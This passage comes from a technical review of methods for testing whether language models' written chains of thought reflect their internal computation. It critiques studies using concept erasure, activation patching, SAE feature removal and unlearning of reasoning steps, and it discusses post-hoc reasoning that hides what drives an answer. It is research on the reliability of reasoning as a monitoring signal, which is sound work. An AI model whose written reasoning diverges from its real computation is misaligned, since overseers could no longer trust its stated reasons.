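- **Remove the value everywhere it is held.** That includes the question, the equals signs, later mentions and any punctuation that works like a register token.

Belrose and colleagues' random control for concept scrubbing matched the number of directions removed but not the size of the change, so it can't rule out the damage that the Pythia results suggest. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a stricter control when it erased negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT with LEACE, one layer at a time. It compared each edit with a random removal of matched energy. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distances within pairs of minimally different sentences by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the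 random removal. But the edits weren't always specific to the intended concept. On a set of five tasks, they passed 8 of 11 specificity tests.

### What a scrub of written reasoning would need

A brief search found no study that applies LEACE to activations from a chain of thought. The arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues used would suit the method, since the researcher knows every intermediate result. But if every problem says "B = A + 5", then A and B always vary together, and erasing A also erases the answer, B. Varying the 5 weakens this correlation but does not remove it, because larger values of A still tend to go with larger values of B. The researcher would have to choose the numbers so that A and B were uncorrelated, or measure how much of B the eraser removed.

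A scrub that covers every position, including the written "7", blocks both the text route and the activation route. If the answer then changes, and the checks rule out general damage, it depended on the value, but the model could have taken that value from either route. To separate the routes, a researcher could repeat the scrub everywhere except at the written "7". If the model then answers 12 again, the written digit is enough to restore the answer.

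LEACE would also have to work on text that the model writes while its activations are being edited. Researchers fit LEACE to activations from existing text. If the edit changes what the model writes, later activations may no longer resemble the ones used for fitting, and the averages that LEACE made equal can differ again.

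## What happens when activations from a reasoning run are copied into a direct run?

Erasing a value tests whether a model needs it. Activation patching can instead add information that the model may lack. Researchers run the same question with written reasoning and without it (the direct run), then copy an activation from the reasoning run into the direct run. If the model now gives a correct answer that it failed to give before, the copied activation was sufficient to produce that answer in that setting.

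Suppose the model wrongly answers 11 in a direct run of the running example. In the reasoning run, it has written "B = 7 + 5 =" and is about to write "12". Copying the activation at the second equals sign to the last position of the direct run will probably make the model answer 12. But this doesn't show that the model computes 7 in an ordinary direct run, or that it used the written 7 to get 12 in the reasoning run. The copy would have worked just as well if the model had reached 12 before writing anything.

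Copying an activation can also succeed for less interesting reasons. The activation may make the model start writing out steps, or make it more likely to write a number of any kind. It may also affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which was the concern in the dispute over patching single directions. A failed copy is ambiguous too, because the direct run's other activations may conflict with the copied one.

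Copying activations from a different problem is more informative than copying them from the same problem. If the direct run then gives the other problem's answer, a general improvement in the model's reasoning can't explain the change. Kudo and colleagues copied activations between different problems, but both runs were reasoning runs.

### Features copied before any reasoning is written

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied SAE features rather than whole activations. They used two Pythia models, one with 70 million parameters and 6 layers, the other with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

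In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt contained three worked examples with step-by-step solutions, followed by the problem. In the other condition, it contained only the problem. The researchers took the activation at layer 2 and the last token of each prompt, and trained a separate SAE for each condition. They then replaced some of the feature strengths from the plain prompt with those from the prompt with examples, decoded the result, and let the model continue. They measured the effect on the correct answer:

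$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{unpatched}}(\text{answer})$$

With natural logarithms, a change of +2.5 multiplies the answer's probability by about 12. The researchers copied the features whose strengths differed most between the two prompts. They copied 20 features to test how the effect varied across problems, and between 2 and 128 features to test how it varied with the number copied. Each test covered up to 1,000 problems.

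| Model | Features per activation entry | Change with 2 features | Change as the number rises to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | Over +2.5 | Falls to about +1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | Over +3.2 | Falls to about +2.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | No gain | Falls to about −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | Below zero | Lowest value about −3 |

In the larger model, copying 20 features raised the correct answer's log-probability on most problems. In the smaller model, gains and losses were about equally common, and some changes were as large as 30. Copying in the opposite direction, from the plain prompt into the prompt with examples, had little effect on the larger model with the smaller dictionary. The result with the larger dictionary is unclear because Chen and colleagues describe a gradually rising curve but interpret it as a gradual loss of performance.

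Surprisingly, randomly chosen features often raised the answer's probability more than the top-ranked ones in the larger model. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models, and describe the difference between the two models as a clear scale threshold.

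### Why the feature experiment doesn't test written reasoning

When the researchers took the activation, the model had only read other people's solutions to three other problems and hadn't written any reasoning itself. Only one of the two prompts contains examples, so the copied features may indicate the expected format or that the text is a series of mathematics problems. A better comparison would use examples with answers but no steps. Layer 2 is also very early in a 32-layer model, so it is unlikely to contain the result of a multi-step calculation.

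The separate SAEs create another problem, because feature 1 in one dictionary needn't correspond to feature 1 in the other. In the earlier four-feature example, feature 1 had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 4.98, so it contributed (2.988, 3.984, 0). A second SAE might learn the same directions in a different order and give feature 1 the direction (0, 0, 1). Copying the strength into that dictionary would add (0, 0, 4.98), which points in a different direction from the original contribution. The paper doesn't specify which SAE encodes and decodes the patched activation. Using one SAE for both prompts would avoid the mismatch, but that SAE would have to encode activations from a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on.

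Random features might also do well because of the SAE's reconstruction error. *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (Chen, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives a formula for the patch that replaces the whole activation with the decoded features and doesn't add back the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The patch would therefore change the activation even if it copied no features.

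The paper says in one place that the random features were sampled from the full dictionary, and in another that they were sampled from those active on the prompt with examples. If they came from the full dictionary, most were probably inactive on both prompts. For example, if 5% of features are active on at least one of the prompts, two random features are both inactive on both prompts about 90% of the time. Copying them then changes nothing, so any effect comes from the reconstruction. Chen and colleagues report no control for this, such as decoding the plain prompt's own features without copying any.

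An imperfect reconstruction could raise the correct answer's probability even while it damages the model. If the model originally gives that answer a probability of one in a million, almost any disturbance that spreads probability over more tokens will make the answer more likely. The paper doesn't report either model's accuracy on these problems, before or after patching, or whether the probabilities of wrong numbers also rose.

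Two models aren't enough to establish a size threshold, particularly when they differ in more than size. For example, layer 2 is a third of the way through the smaller model but a sixteenth of the way through the larger one. The thesis notes that its experiments cover only small models, one layer and the last token, so they can't show how the effect passes through a model.

Chen and colleagues also offer two kinds of evidence that don't involve patching. First, they had GPT-3.5 describe 50 features per condition and predict each feature's activity from its description. In the larger model, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.056 with the worked examples and −0.013 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.056 means the descriptions predicted almost nothing. Second, more activation entries were near zero with the examples.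 That may make a representation easier to study, but it doesn't show that a model's written steps match its computation.

### Whole activations copied from written reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from reasoning the model had written. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. The two prompts for each question differed only in the system instruction, which was either to reason step by step or to give only the answer.

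The researchers saved the activation at every token of the written reasoning, at three late layers. They copied each one separately into the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. They called an activation "recovering" if the final answer was correct. Averaged over the tasks, 17% of activations were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

These averages are lower than the models' accuracy with the direct prompt, which was 46% for Llama and 52% for Qwen, so a randomly chosen copy lowered accuracy on average. In both models, the share of successful copies exceeded direct accuracy on only two tasks, GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic. Written reasoning also helped most on those tasks, which suggests that some copies worked by making the model write out steps again instead of answering directly.

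For nearly every question, copying at least one of the activations into the direct run produced the right answer, even for many questions where the written reasoning ended in a wrong one. But the researchers tried an average of 185 activations per question in Llama and 238 in Qwen, and questions often had only a few possible answers, so some copies would probably produce the right answer by chance. On Qwen's six yes-or-no tasks, 46% of copies succeeded, about what guessing would give.

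A linear probe predicted which activations were recovering, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen on questions outside its training data. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so Mehrafarin and Konstas checked whether the probe was relying on position. They shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes, which scored only 0.55 and 0.53. Probes trained on one task also scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model, though the average AUC fell to 0.66 and 0.63.

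So the recovering activations do have something in common. It may simply be that the model is about to write an option letter or begin a calculation, since the control holds the position constant but not the upcoming token. At such late layers, much of an activation may represent that token. Han and colleagues found that copying a whole activation usually transferred the upcoming token but hardly ever changed the final answer. Here, the activation is copied into the position where the model begins its reply, so the transferred token may itself become the answer.

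### Directions built with the answer key

Mehrafarin and Konstas then combined the successful copies for each question. They averaged its recovering activations to get $c^+$ and its failed ones to get $c^-$, and used these to set the direction of the last activation in the direct prompt, $z$:

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-, \qquad z' = \lVert z \rVert \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The new activation $z'$ has the same length as $z$ but points along $d$. For example, if $c^+$ is (4, 3) and $c^-$ is (4, 1), then $d$ is (2, 2.5). If $z$ has length 5, then $z'$ is about (3.12, 3.90), whichever way $z$ pointed. The edit therefore keeps only the length of the original activation. The researchers made this edit once, before the model began to answer.

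Average accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with written reasoning. The models wrote 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as with ordinary reasoning. On questions that a model had got wrong with both prompts, the edit produced the right answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The table gives Llama's results for five tasks. The task average is a single direction that combines the directions from all the questions in a task.

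| Task | Direct prompt | Written reasoning | Successful copies | Question's own direction | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 26% | 86% | 32% |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 11% | 82% | 48% |
| Boolean Expressions | 58% | 84% | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Web of Lies | 51% | 92% | 13% | 92% | 48% |
| Movie Recommendation | 63% | 53% | 22% | 86% | 56% |
| All 25 tasks | 46% | 69% | 17% | 85% | 46% |

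The figures for a question's own direction don't measure how well the model could solve new questions. The researchers decided which activations were recovering by comparing each patched answer with the correct one, so the direction already contains information from the answer key. If the correct answer is "Yes", $c^+$ is the average of activations that led to "Yes", and $c^-$ is the average of those that led to "No" or to no usable answer. Pointing the activation towards $c^+$ and away from $c^-$ should produce "Yes" even if the direction contains nothing about how to solve the problem.

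Results on Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes, support this explanation. In Qwen, the probe for recovering activations scored 0.52, little better than guessing, so it found no general sign that an activation was useful. Yet using each question's own direction raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. We would expect both results if each direction mainly encoded "Yes" or "No", because activations that succeed on a "Yes" question would then fail on a "No" question.

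The results from averaging the directions within each task also fit this explanation. If most directions encode particular answers, averaging them should cancel the useful part, and accuracy did stay close to the direct prompt's, at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The average raised accuracy by more than ten points only on GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic. On those tasks, the directions from individual questions also made the models write short calculations, such as "$21 + $50 = $71", so the part that survives averaging may be a tendency to work in steps.

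Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that a written chain isn't the shortest way to reach the accuracy they achieved. Their arithmetic results show that a much shorter chain can be enough once the model starts from the right activation. But finding that activation required the full chain, the correct answer and a separate run for every copied token. When they trained a simple predictor to find the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed the same as with the direct prompt. They acknowledge this limit and leave a better predictor to future work.

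Researchers could test whether the directions carry solutions or just answers by choosing a wrong option, labeling the activations that led to it as "recovering", and repeating the procedure. If the model then gave the wrong option just as reliably, the high accuracy would be weak evidence of reasoning.

### Patching from every step of the chain

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) also copied activations from every token of the written reasoning, but used the outputs of individual attention heads. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 32 short word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Each prompt contained one example, with written steps in the reasoning run and only an answer in the direct run. This avoids the main flaw in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

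The researchers copied head outputs from the reasoning run into the direct run just after the words "The answer is". They first copied one head's output at a time, and no single head made a meaningful difference. They then grouped the source tokens by part of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and for each group selected the three heads whose outputs brought the direct run closest to the reasoning run. Finally, they copied the outputs of all the selected heads together.

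To measure closeness, they compared the two runs' probabilities for the first token of the answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The divergence between two distributions is measured here on a scale from 0, when they are identical, to about 0.69, when they don't overlap. Copying the selected heads reduced the average divergence by about 38%, from 0.3865 to 0.2415. The effect varied considerably between problems. The probability of the answer token rose from 45.4% to 85.5% in one addition problem but fell from 23.9% to 2.5% in one subtraction problem.

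Dura and colleagues also measured the correct token's score minus that of its closest rival. If this margin is −1 in the direct run, 3 in the reasoning run and 1 after patching, the patch has recovered half the gap between the two runs. Copying activations from the same problem worked best on this measure too. Copying from a different problem helped less, and inserting random activations did not produce the same improvement. The researchers infer that the selected heads carry both problem-specific and reusable information.

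That is plausible, but the design favours the real activations. For each problem, the researchers chose the heads that worked best and reported the result on that same problem. They also chose the best heads for the random control, but there they had only one random activation per head, whereas in the main experiment they could choose among several parts of speech. The source tokens also seem to include the "is" in the reasoning run's own "The answer is", so a head output from that position may simply carry the answer the model is about to write.

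Dura and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads, which a successful copy can't show. They set the heads' outputs to zero and counted how many of the 32 problems the model still solved. In the equation condition, the model saw only a sum such as "14 + 312 =".

| Heads set to zero | Equation only | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Selected by copying from the same problem | 3 | 4 | 0 |
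| Selected by response to random activations | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

With written reasoning, removing the selected heads left no correct answers, while removing the same number of random heads left 12. The third row gives a stricter comparison, using heads selected for their response to meaningless activations. These were nearly as important, and the two sets differed by only four problems. Dura and colleagues suggest that this control picks out heads that are especially sensitive to disturbance, but some heads in the main set could be too.

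The selected heads also mattered for direct answers and bare equations, so they aren't specific to written reasoning. Without them, the model sometimes left out the phrase "The answer is", confused the example with the actual problem, or wrote garbled numbers. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting reasoning along with several other functions.

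## What happens to the answer when features shared with the reasoning are removed?

Chen and colleagues' copying experiment tested whether SAE features could raise the probability of the right answer, but not whether the model normally relies on those features. Testing that requires removing the features and checking whether the answer gets worse. Wang and colleagues did this with features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after written reasoning.

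The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. The questions came from GSM8K and three multiple-choice datasets, LogiQA for logic and OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy for science. The experiments included only questions on which a model gave the same answer in both runs.

### Finding and removing the shared features

The model answers a question directly. It then writes a chain of thought, reads the question again together with that chain, and answers a second time. In both runs, the researchers take the activation at the position where the model produces its answer. They encode both activations with the same SAE, so each feature has the same direction in both runs. This was not guaranteed for Chen and colleagues, who used separate dictionaries. Each layer has its own SAE, from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope.

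Let $f_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the direct run and $g_i$ its strength in the reasoning run, and let $F$ and $G$ be the sets of features active in each. Three measures describe how much the runs have in common:

$$\text{cosine} = \frac{f \cdot g}{\lVert f \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F \cup G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} g_i}{\sum_{i \in F} f_i}$$

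The researchers then subtract the shared features from the direct run's activation $x$, which gives an edited activation $x'$, and measure how far the probability of the model's answer $\hat{y}$ falls:

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

Suppose a model answers 12 to the running example in both runs, and four features have these invented strengths:

| Feature | Direct run | Reasoning run |
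|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

Features 1 and 2 are active in both runs. The cosine is 26/(5.10 × 5.74), or about 0.89, the Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5, and the recall is 7/8, or about 0.88. The researchers would subtract 4 times the direction of feature 1 and 3 times the direction of feature 2 from the direct run's activation. If the probability of "12" then fell from 0.8 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ would be 0.5.

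### How far the answer's probability fell

The table gives average falls in percentage points for three of the five models. The researchers compared removing the shared features with removing random samples of the direct run's other active features. One sample had the same number of features as the shared set, and the other changed the activation by the same amount. They also removed the direct run's strongest features, whether or not the reasoning run shared them.

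| Model and dataset | Shared features | Others, same number | Others, same size of change | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 37.1 | 19.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 14.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-Easy | 81.0 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 35.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
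| Qwen3 8B, ARC-Easy | 92.4 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, LogiQA | 64.2 | 17.2 | 14.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 16.9 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 18.8 |

In every row of the table, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability more than either random removal did. In Llama, the random removals often had about half as large an effect as removing the shared features, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect of random removal as close to zero.

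Llama's controls also had too few features to sample from. On LogiQA, Llama had an average of 13.4 shared features and only 4.2 others, so a sample of the others can't match the shared set in number and may not match it in size. Qwen3 8B had about 50 of each on OpenBookQA, and the gap there was still wide, at 79.8 points against 17.0.

Removing the strongest features had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the shared features matter, since they weren't chosen for their strength. But the two sets may largely overlap. For Qwen3 8B on LogiQA, the average cosine similarity was 0.87 and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.43. Cosine similarity gives more weight to strong features, while Jaccard similarity counts all features equally, so we would expect this gap if the runs shared their strong features but differed in their weak ones.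 Testing whether sharing matters independently of strength would require comparing shared and unshared features of equal strength.

### Losing the answer, or losing the ability to answer

A fall in the answer's probability doesn't show what information the removed features encoded. On ARC-Easy, the probability of Qwen3 8B's original answer fell by an average of 92.4 points, leaving it at 7.6% at most on average. If the removal had erased only the information about which of the four options was right, the model could still have chosen one, and its original answer would have had a probability of about 25% on average. So the removal must have done something more, such as stopping the model from writing an option letter at all.

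The effect in the first layer also suggests this. For both Qwen models, the median ratio of the fall at each layer to the fall at the first layer stayed close to 1 throughout, so removing the shared features from the first layer was about as harmful as removing them later. After one layer, the activation at the answer position holds little except the last token of the prompt and information from one round of attention, and the model can hardly have worked out a logic problem by then. The activation may well represent that an answer comes next, which would be true in both runs.

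Wang and colleagues made two checks for features of this general kind. First, they gave the model each option letter on its own and noted which features became active. They then removed all the direct run's features except those for the letters. The effect was 99.7% as large as before, so they conclude that it doesn't come from encoding the answer letter. But the check covers only features that respond to reading "B", which may differ from those that prepare the model to write "B". It also leaves the letter features in place while removing nearly everything else. If removing the rest is enough to break the output, the result will be near 100% whatever the letter features do.

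Second, they looked for features that were in the shared set on more than 90% of a dataset's questions, and left these out of the removal. All of the effect remained in both Qwen models, but only 49% remained in Gemma 2 9B on LogiQA and 30% in Llama. The paper reports an average of 87% across 15 model-dataset pairs, but the ratios it lists average about 82%.

Removing only the common features from Gemma 2 9B lowered the probability by 39 points on LogiQA, almost as much as the 41 from removing the whole shared set. Generic features alone can therefore account for most of the effect in that model. Llama's result is even harder to reconcile with features specific to each question, because its shared sets in this check drew on only 45 to 53 different features across a whole dataset, out of the tens of thousands in its dictionary.

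### Overlap, depth and model family

The overlap between the two runs barely predicted the effect of removing their shared features. Wang and colleagues divided the questions at the median cosine and at the median $\Delta p$. If the two measures were unrelated, about half of the questions with high overlap would also have a high $\Delta p$. The actual share was 54%, or 1.08 times as many, a ratio known as the lift. The researchers' explanation is that a model with shared features can also have other ways to reach the answer. On ARC-Easy there was also little variation to predict, because the median $\Delta p$ for both Qwen models was 1.00.

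They report that the effect generally peaks in the middle-to-late layers. On LogiQA, it peaked at layer 25 of 32 in Llama, 31 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B and 34 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but at layer 1 in Gemma 2 2B. On mathematics, however, it peaked in the first quarter of the layers in four of the five models.

The effect was fairly even across layers in the Qwen models, but in Llama it differed by up to 30 points between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect different kinds of faithfulness, spread through the model in Qwen and confined to a few layers in Llama. The difference may also come from the SAEs, since Qwen's have exactly 100 active features at a time and Llama's had about 18. Changing the sparsity or width of the SAEs made little difference within the Gemma and Qwen families, but the researchers report no such test for Llama.

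They also conclude that larger models are more faithful. On LogiQA, the answer's probability fell by an average of 35.6 points for Gemma 2 9B and 19.7 for Gemma 2 2B. But this fall, $\Delta p$, can't exceed the probability the model originally gave its answer, so it can be larger for a more confident model. Dividing $\Delta p$ by the fall from removing all active features partly corrects for this, and the Qwen models then differ less, at 0.96 and 0.90.

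Wang and colleagues' evidence that important features can go unmentioned in the written reasoning comes from individual questions. In one LogiQA question about the decline of Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B's shared features at layer 21 included one for exam-style text translated from Chinese, but the model's reasoning never mentioned translation or exams. Removing all the shared features at that layer lowered the answer's probability by 36 points. This shows that some features in an important set go unmentioned, but not that the translation feature itself affected the answer. The researchers also picked out that feature by hand, and its description came from a language model.

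### From the direct answer to the written steps

The main test edits a run with no written reasoning, so it can only show what a direct answer depends on. Wang and colleagues still interpret a high $\Delta p$ as greater faithfulness and a low one as a possible sign of post-hoc reasoning.

That interpretation could be backwards. If a model works out the answer while it processes the question, then writes reasoning that has no effect, both runs would share the features for that answer, and removing them would hurt the direct answer. Post-hoc reasoning would therefore produce a high $\Delta p$. A model that needs its written steps might use quite different features to reach the answer in the two runs, which would produce a low $\Delta p$.

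The choice of questions makes this more likely. Keeping only questions on which both runs agree prevents the benefit of reasoning from distorting the comparison, but it excludes every case where reasoning changed the answer. For GSM8K that is a large omission, because in Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests Llama 3.1 8B solved most of these problems only with written steps. Wang and colleagues say their measure defines faithfulness as the reuse of causally important features, and they don't claim to have settled the wider question.

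They also removed the shared features from the reasoning run, again at the answer position. On the multiple-choice datasets, the effects were similar to those in the direct run. For Qwen3 8B on ARC-Easy, the probability fell by 86 points, compared with 94 in the direct run. They argue that the features therefore can't be shallow shortcuts that become irrelevant once the model has reasoned. But the model needs to produce an option letter in both runs, so removing features for producing that letter would also lower the probability in both. The removal also leaves the chain of thought intact, and the model has already read all of it by the answer position.

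On GSM8K, which the table with these results omits, removing the strongest features lowered the answer's probability in Qwen3 8B by 73.9 points in the reasoning run and 18.8 in the direct run. The two runs may therefore be much less alike on mathematics.

Removing features throughout the reasoning run can also affect the steps themselves. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed 25 features associated with reasoning at one layer of Qwen3-4B, both while the model read the question and while it wrote. Accuracy fell substantially on GSM8K and on a collection of harder reasoning tasks, although the responses stayed long. This comes closer to testing whether the reasoning matters, but the long responses don't rule out general damage to the model. Cheng and colleagues' suppression test has the same problem.

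### Unlearning one written step

None of these removals depends on what the chain of thought says. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, instead removed the content of a written reasoning step from the model's weights. They argue that deleting a sentence from the text isn't enough, because the information may remain in the weights.

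For example, Llama 3 8B had to say whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its first reasoning step was that Eminem is a skilled rapper, which doesn't necessarily make him good at mathematics. The researchers trained a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, then asked it the same question with no written reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as faithful. They repeated this for every step, each time starting from the original model, and counted the chain as faithful if training against any one step changed the answer.

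The training method, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of a chosen text while a penalty keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original. Tutek and colleagues used it for five rounds per step and updated only the second weight matrix in each feed-forward network, where earlier work located stored facts. They targeted nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because training on every word tended to leave the models unable to write out reasoning at all.

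They tested four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on roughly 230 questions from each of four datasets. They also ran a version of Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed, first for the unlearning test and then for the inserted-mistake test.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
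| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed more answers in most cases. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text tests may underestimate faithfulness.

Unlearning reduced the probability of the target step by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. The training could also damage the model in other ways. In tests for this, accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points, and 94.8% to 99.5% of answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same.

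That last figure sounds reassuring, but a chain has several steps and each gives the answer another chance to change by accident. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, 95.7% of unrelated answers survived the unlearning of a step, and the chains in that dataset had 8.5 steps on average. If accidental changes were independent, at least one would occur in

$$1 - 0.957^{8.5} \approx 31\%$$

of chains, which is the rate the researchers observed. The estimate is probably too high, since the same few fragile answers may change again and again, and some of the other questions may rely on the unlearned fact. On ARC-Challenge, the same calculation gives 13% for this model, well below the observed 40%. A direct control would unlearn an equal number of steps from other questions and count how often the answer changed.

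Tutek and colleagues found that the more strongly they unlearned the reasoning steps, the more often the answers changed, with a correlation of about 0.94 across models, datasets and training strengths. They take this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful. But they acknowledge that stronger unlearning also does more damage to the model, so the correlation doesn't show whether the answers changed because of that damage or because the model relied on the steps. They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer, and the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the step's measured effect.

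Even if every changed answer is genuine, the model answers the final question without writing any reasoning. The test can therefore show that the model's direct answer relies on knowledge that the chain also states, but not that writing the step helped. It still comes closer than the shared features do to checking whether the text is accurate. Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers could use only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed. They also chose knowledge questions because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. It would be hard to make a model forget that 3 + 4 = 7 in one problem without affecting its other sums.

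### Training models to score well

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether the unlearning test and the text tests measure the same thing. They sampled several chains per question and trained models to prefer the ones that scored best on one test, then measured how scores on the other tests changed. They scored each chain by the share of steps that change the answer, rather than by whether any step does. If unlearning changes the answer for two of eight steps, the score is 0.25.

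Training for a high unlearning score usually raised the text scores, in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Training on the text tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons. Training on one text test improved the score on another less often, in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different properties, and that the unlearning score is the more reliable one to train on.

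The gains were small, however. Training on the best text test, which replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, raised the unlearning score on OpenBookQA by 0.04, or one more step in every 25. Training directly on the unlearning score did only slightly better. Most of these tests also give a higher score when the answer changes, so a model whose answers had simply become easier to change would improve on several of them.

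### When another copy hides the dependence

Removing a feature can leave the answer unchanged even when the answer depends on the information that feature carries. Suppose a model stores the value 7 in two places and answers 12 with probability 0.9 if at least one copy remains, but 0.1 if both are removed. A researcher who removed one copy at a time would see no change and conclude that the answer did not depend on the 7.

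Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by removing all the shared features at once, but they do so at only one layer and one position, and later layers can retrieve the information again from elsewhere. Tutek and colleagues unlearn one step at a time. If two steps rest on the same fact, or two separate arguments support the same answer, the one that remains can preserve the answer. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. This assumes that the changes they do find come from the unlearned content. Unlearning steps in pairs would reveal some of the hidden dependence, but would also damage the model more.

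The opposite mistake is to treat every feature the answer depends on as part of the reasoning. A feature that makes the model write a number is necessary for answering 12, but it has nothing to do with 7. Copying that feature into another problem helps reveal the mistake, because it wouldn't transfer the 7.

Wang and colleagues also tested sufficiency, using shared features from the same problem. They replaced the direct run's activation with zeros, which removed the answer, then put back only the shared features. On average, this fully restored the answer's probability, while an equal number of features drawn at random from all the active ones recovered 45% of the lost probability. In Llama, the random features recovered more than 90%, probably because most of its active features were shared ones. The test shows that the shared features contain enough for the model to give its answer, but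 it restores the answer and the instruction to write it together. Putting back the shared features from a different question, and checking whether the model gave that question's answer, would begin to separate the two.

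## Does the answer follow the written steps or the hidden state behind them?

Wang and colleagues removed features at the position where the model gives its answer. Information about the 7 could have reached that position from the written digit or from activations the model computed before writing it, and their edit removes the information in either case. To find out which source the model relies on, a researcher has to give the two sources different values and see which one the answer matches.

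### Different values in the text and in the activations

Suppose the model has written "A = 3 + 4 = 7" and must now give B immediately. The researcher changes the written "7" to "8" and lets the model continue. The activations at the positions before it stay the same, because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

Changing the hidden state while keeping the text is harder. Copying every earlier activation, at every layer, from a problem in which A = 3 + 5 would have the same effect as typing "3 + 5" into the question. The edit should change only the part of the activations that represents the sum, so that it represents 8 instead of 7, and leave the parts that represent the 3, the 4 and the other tokens as they were. A probe or an SAE can help find the part that represents the sum.

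After a narrow edit, the model can still add 3 and 4 again, which complicates the results:

| Written A | Hidden A | What the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 13: the text prevails. 12: the activations prevail, or the model adds 3 and 4 again. |
| 7 | 8 | 13: the activations prevail. 12: the text prevails, or the model adds again. |
| 8 | 8 | 13: the model uses at least one of them. 12: it adds again, or the edit missed a copy of the 7. |
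| 8 | 9 | 13: the text prevails. 14: the activations prevail. 12: as in the row above. |

The most informative version puts an 8 in the text and a 9 in the activations, because each source of A then leads to a different answer. A model may draw on several sources, so comparing the probabilities of 12, 13 and 14 is more useful than recording only the model's answer. An answer such as 40 would suggest that the edit had damaged the model.

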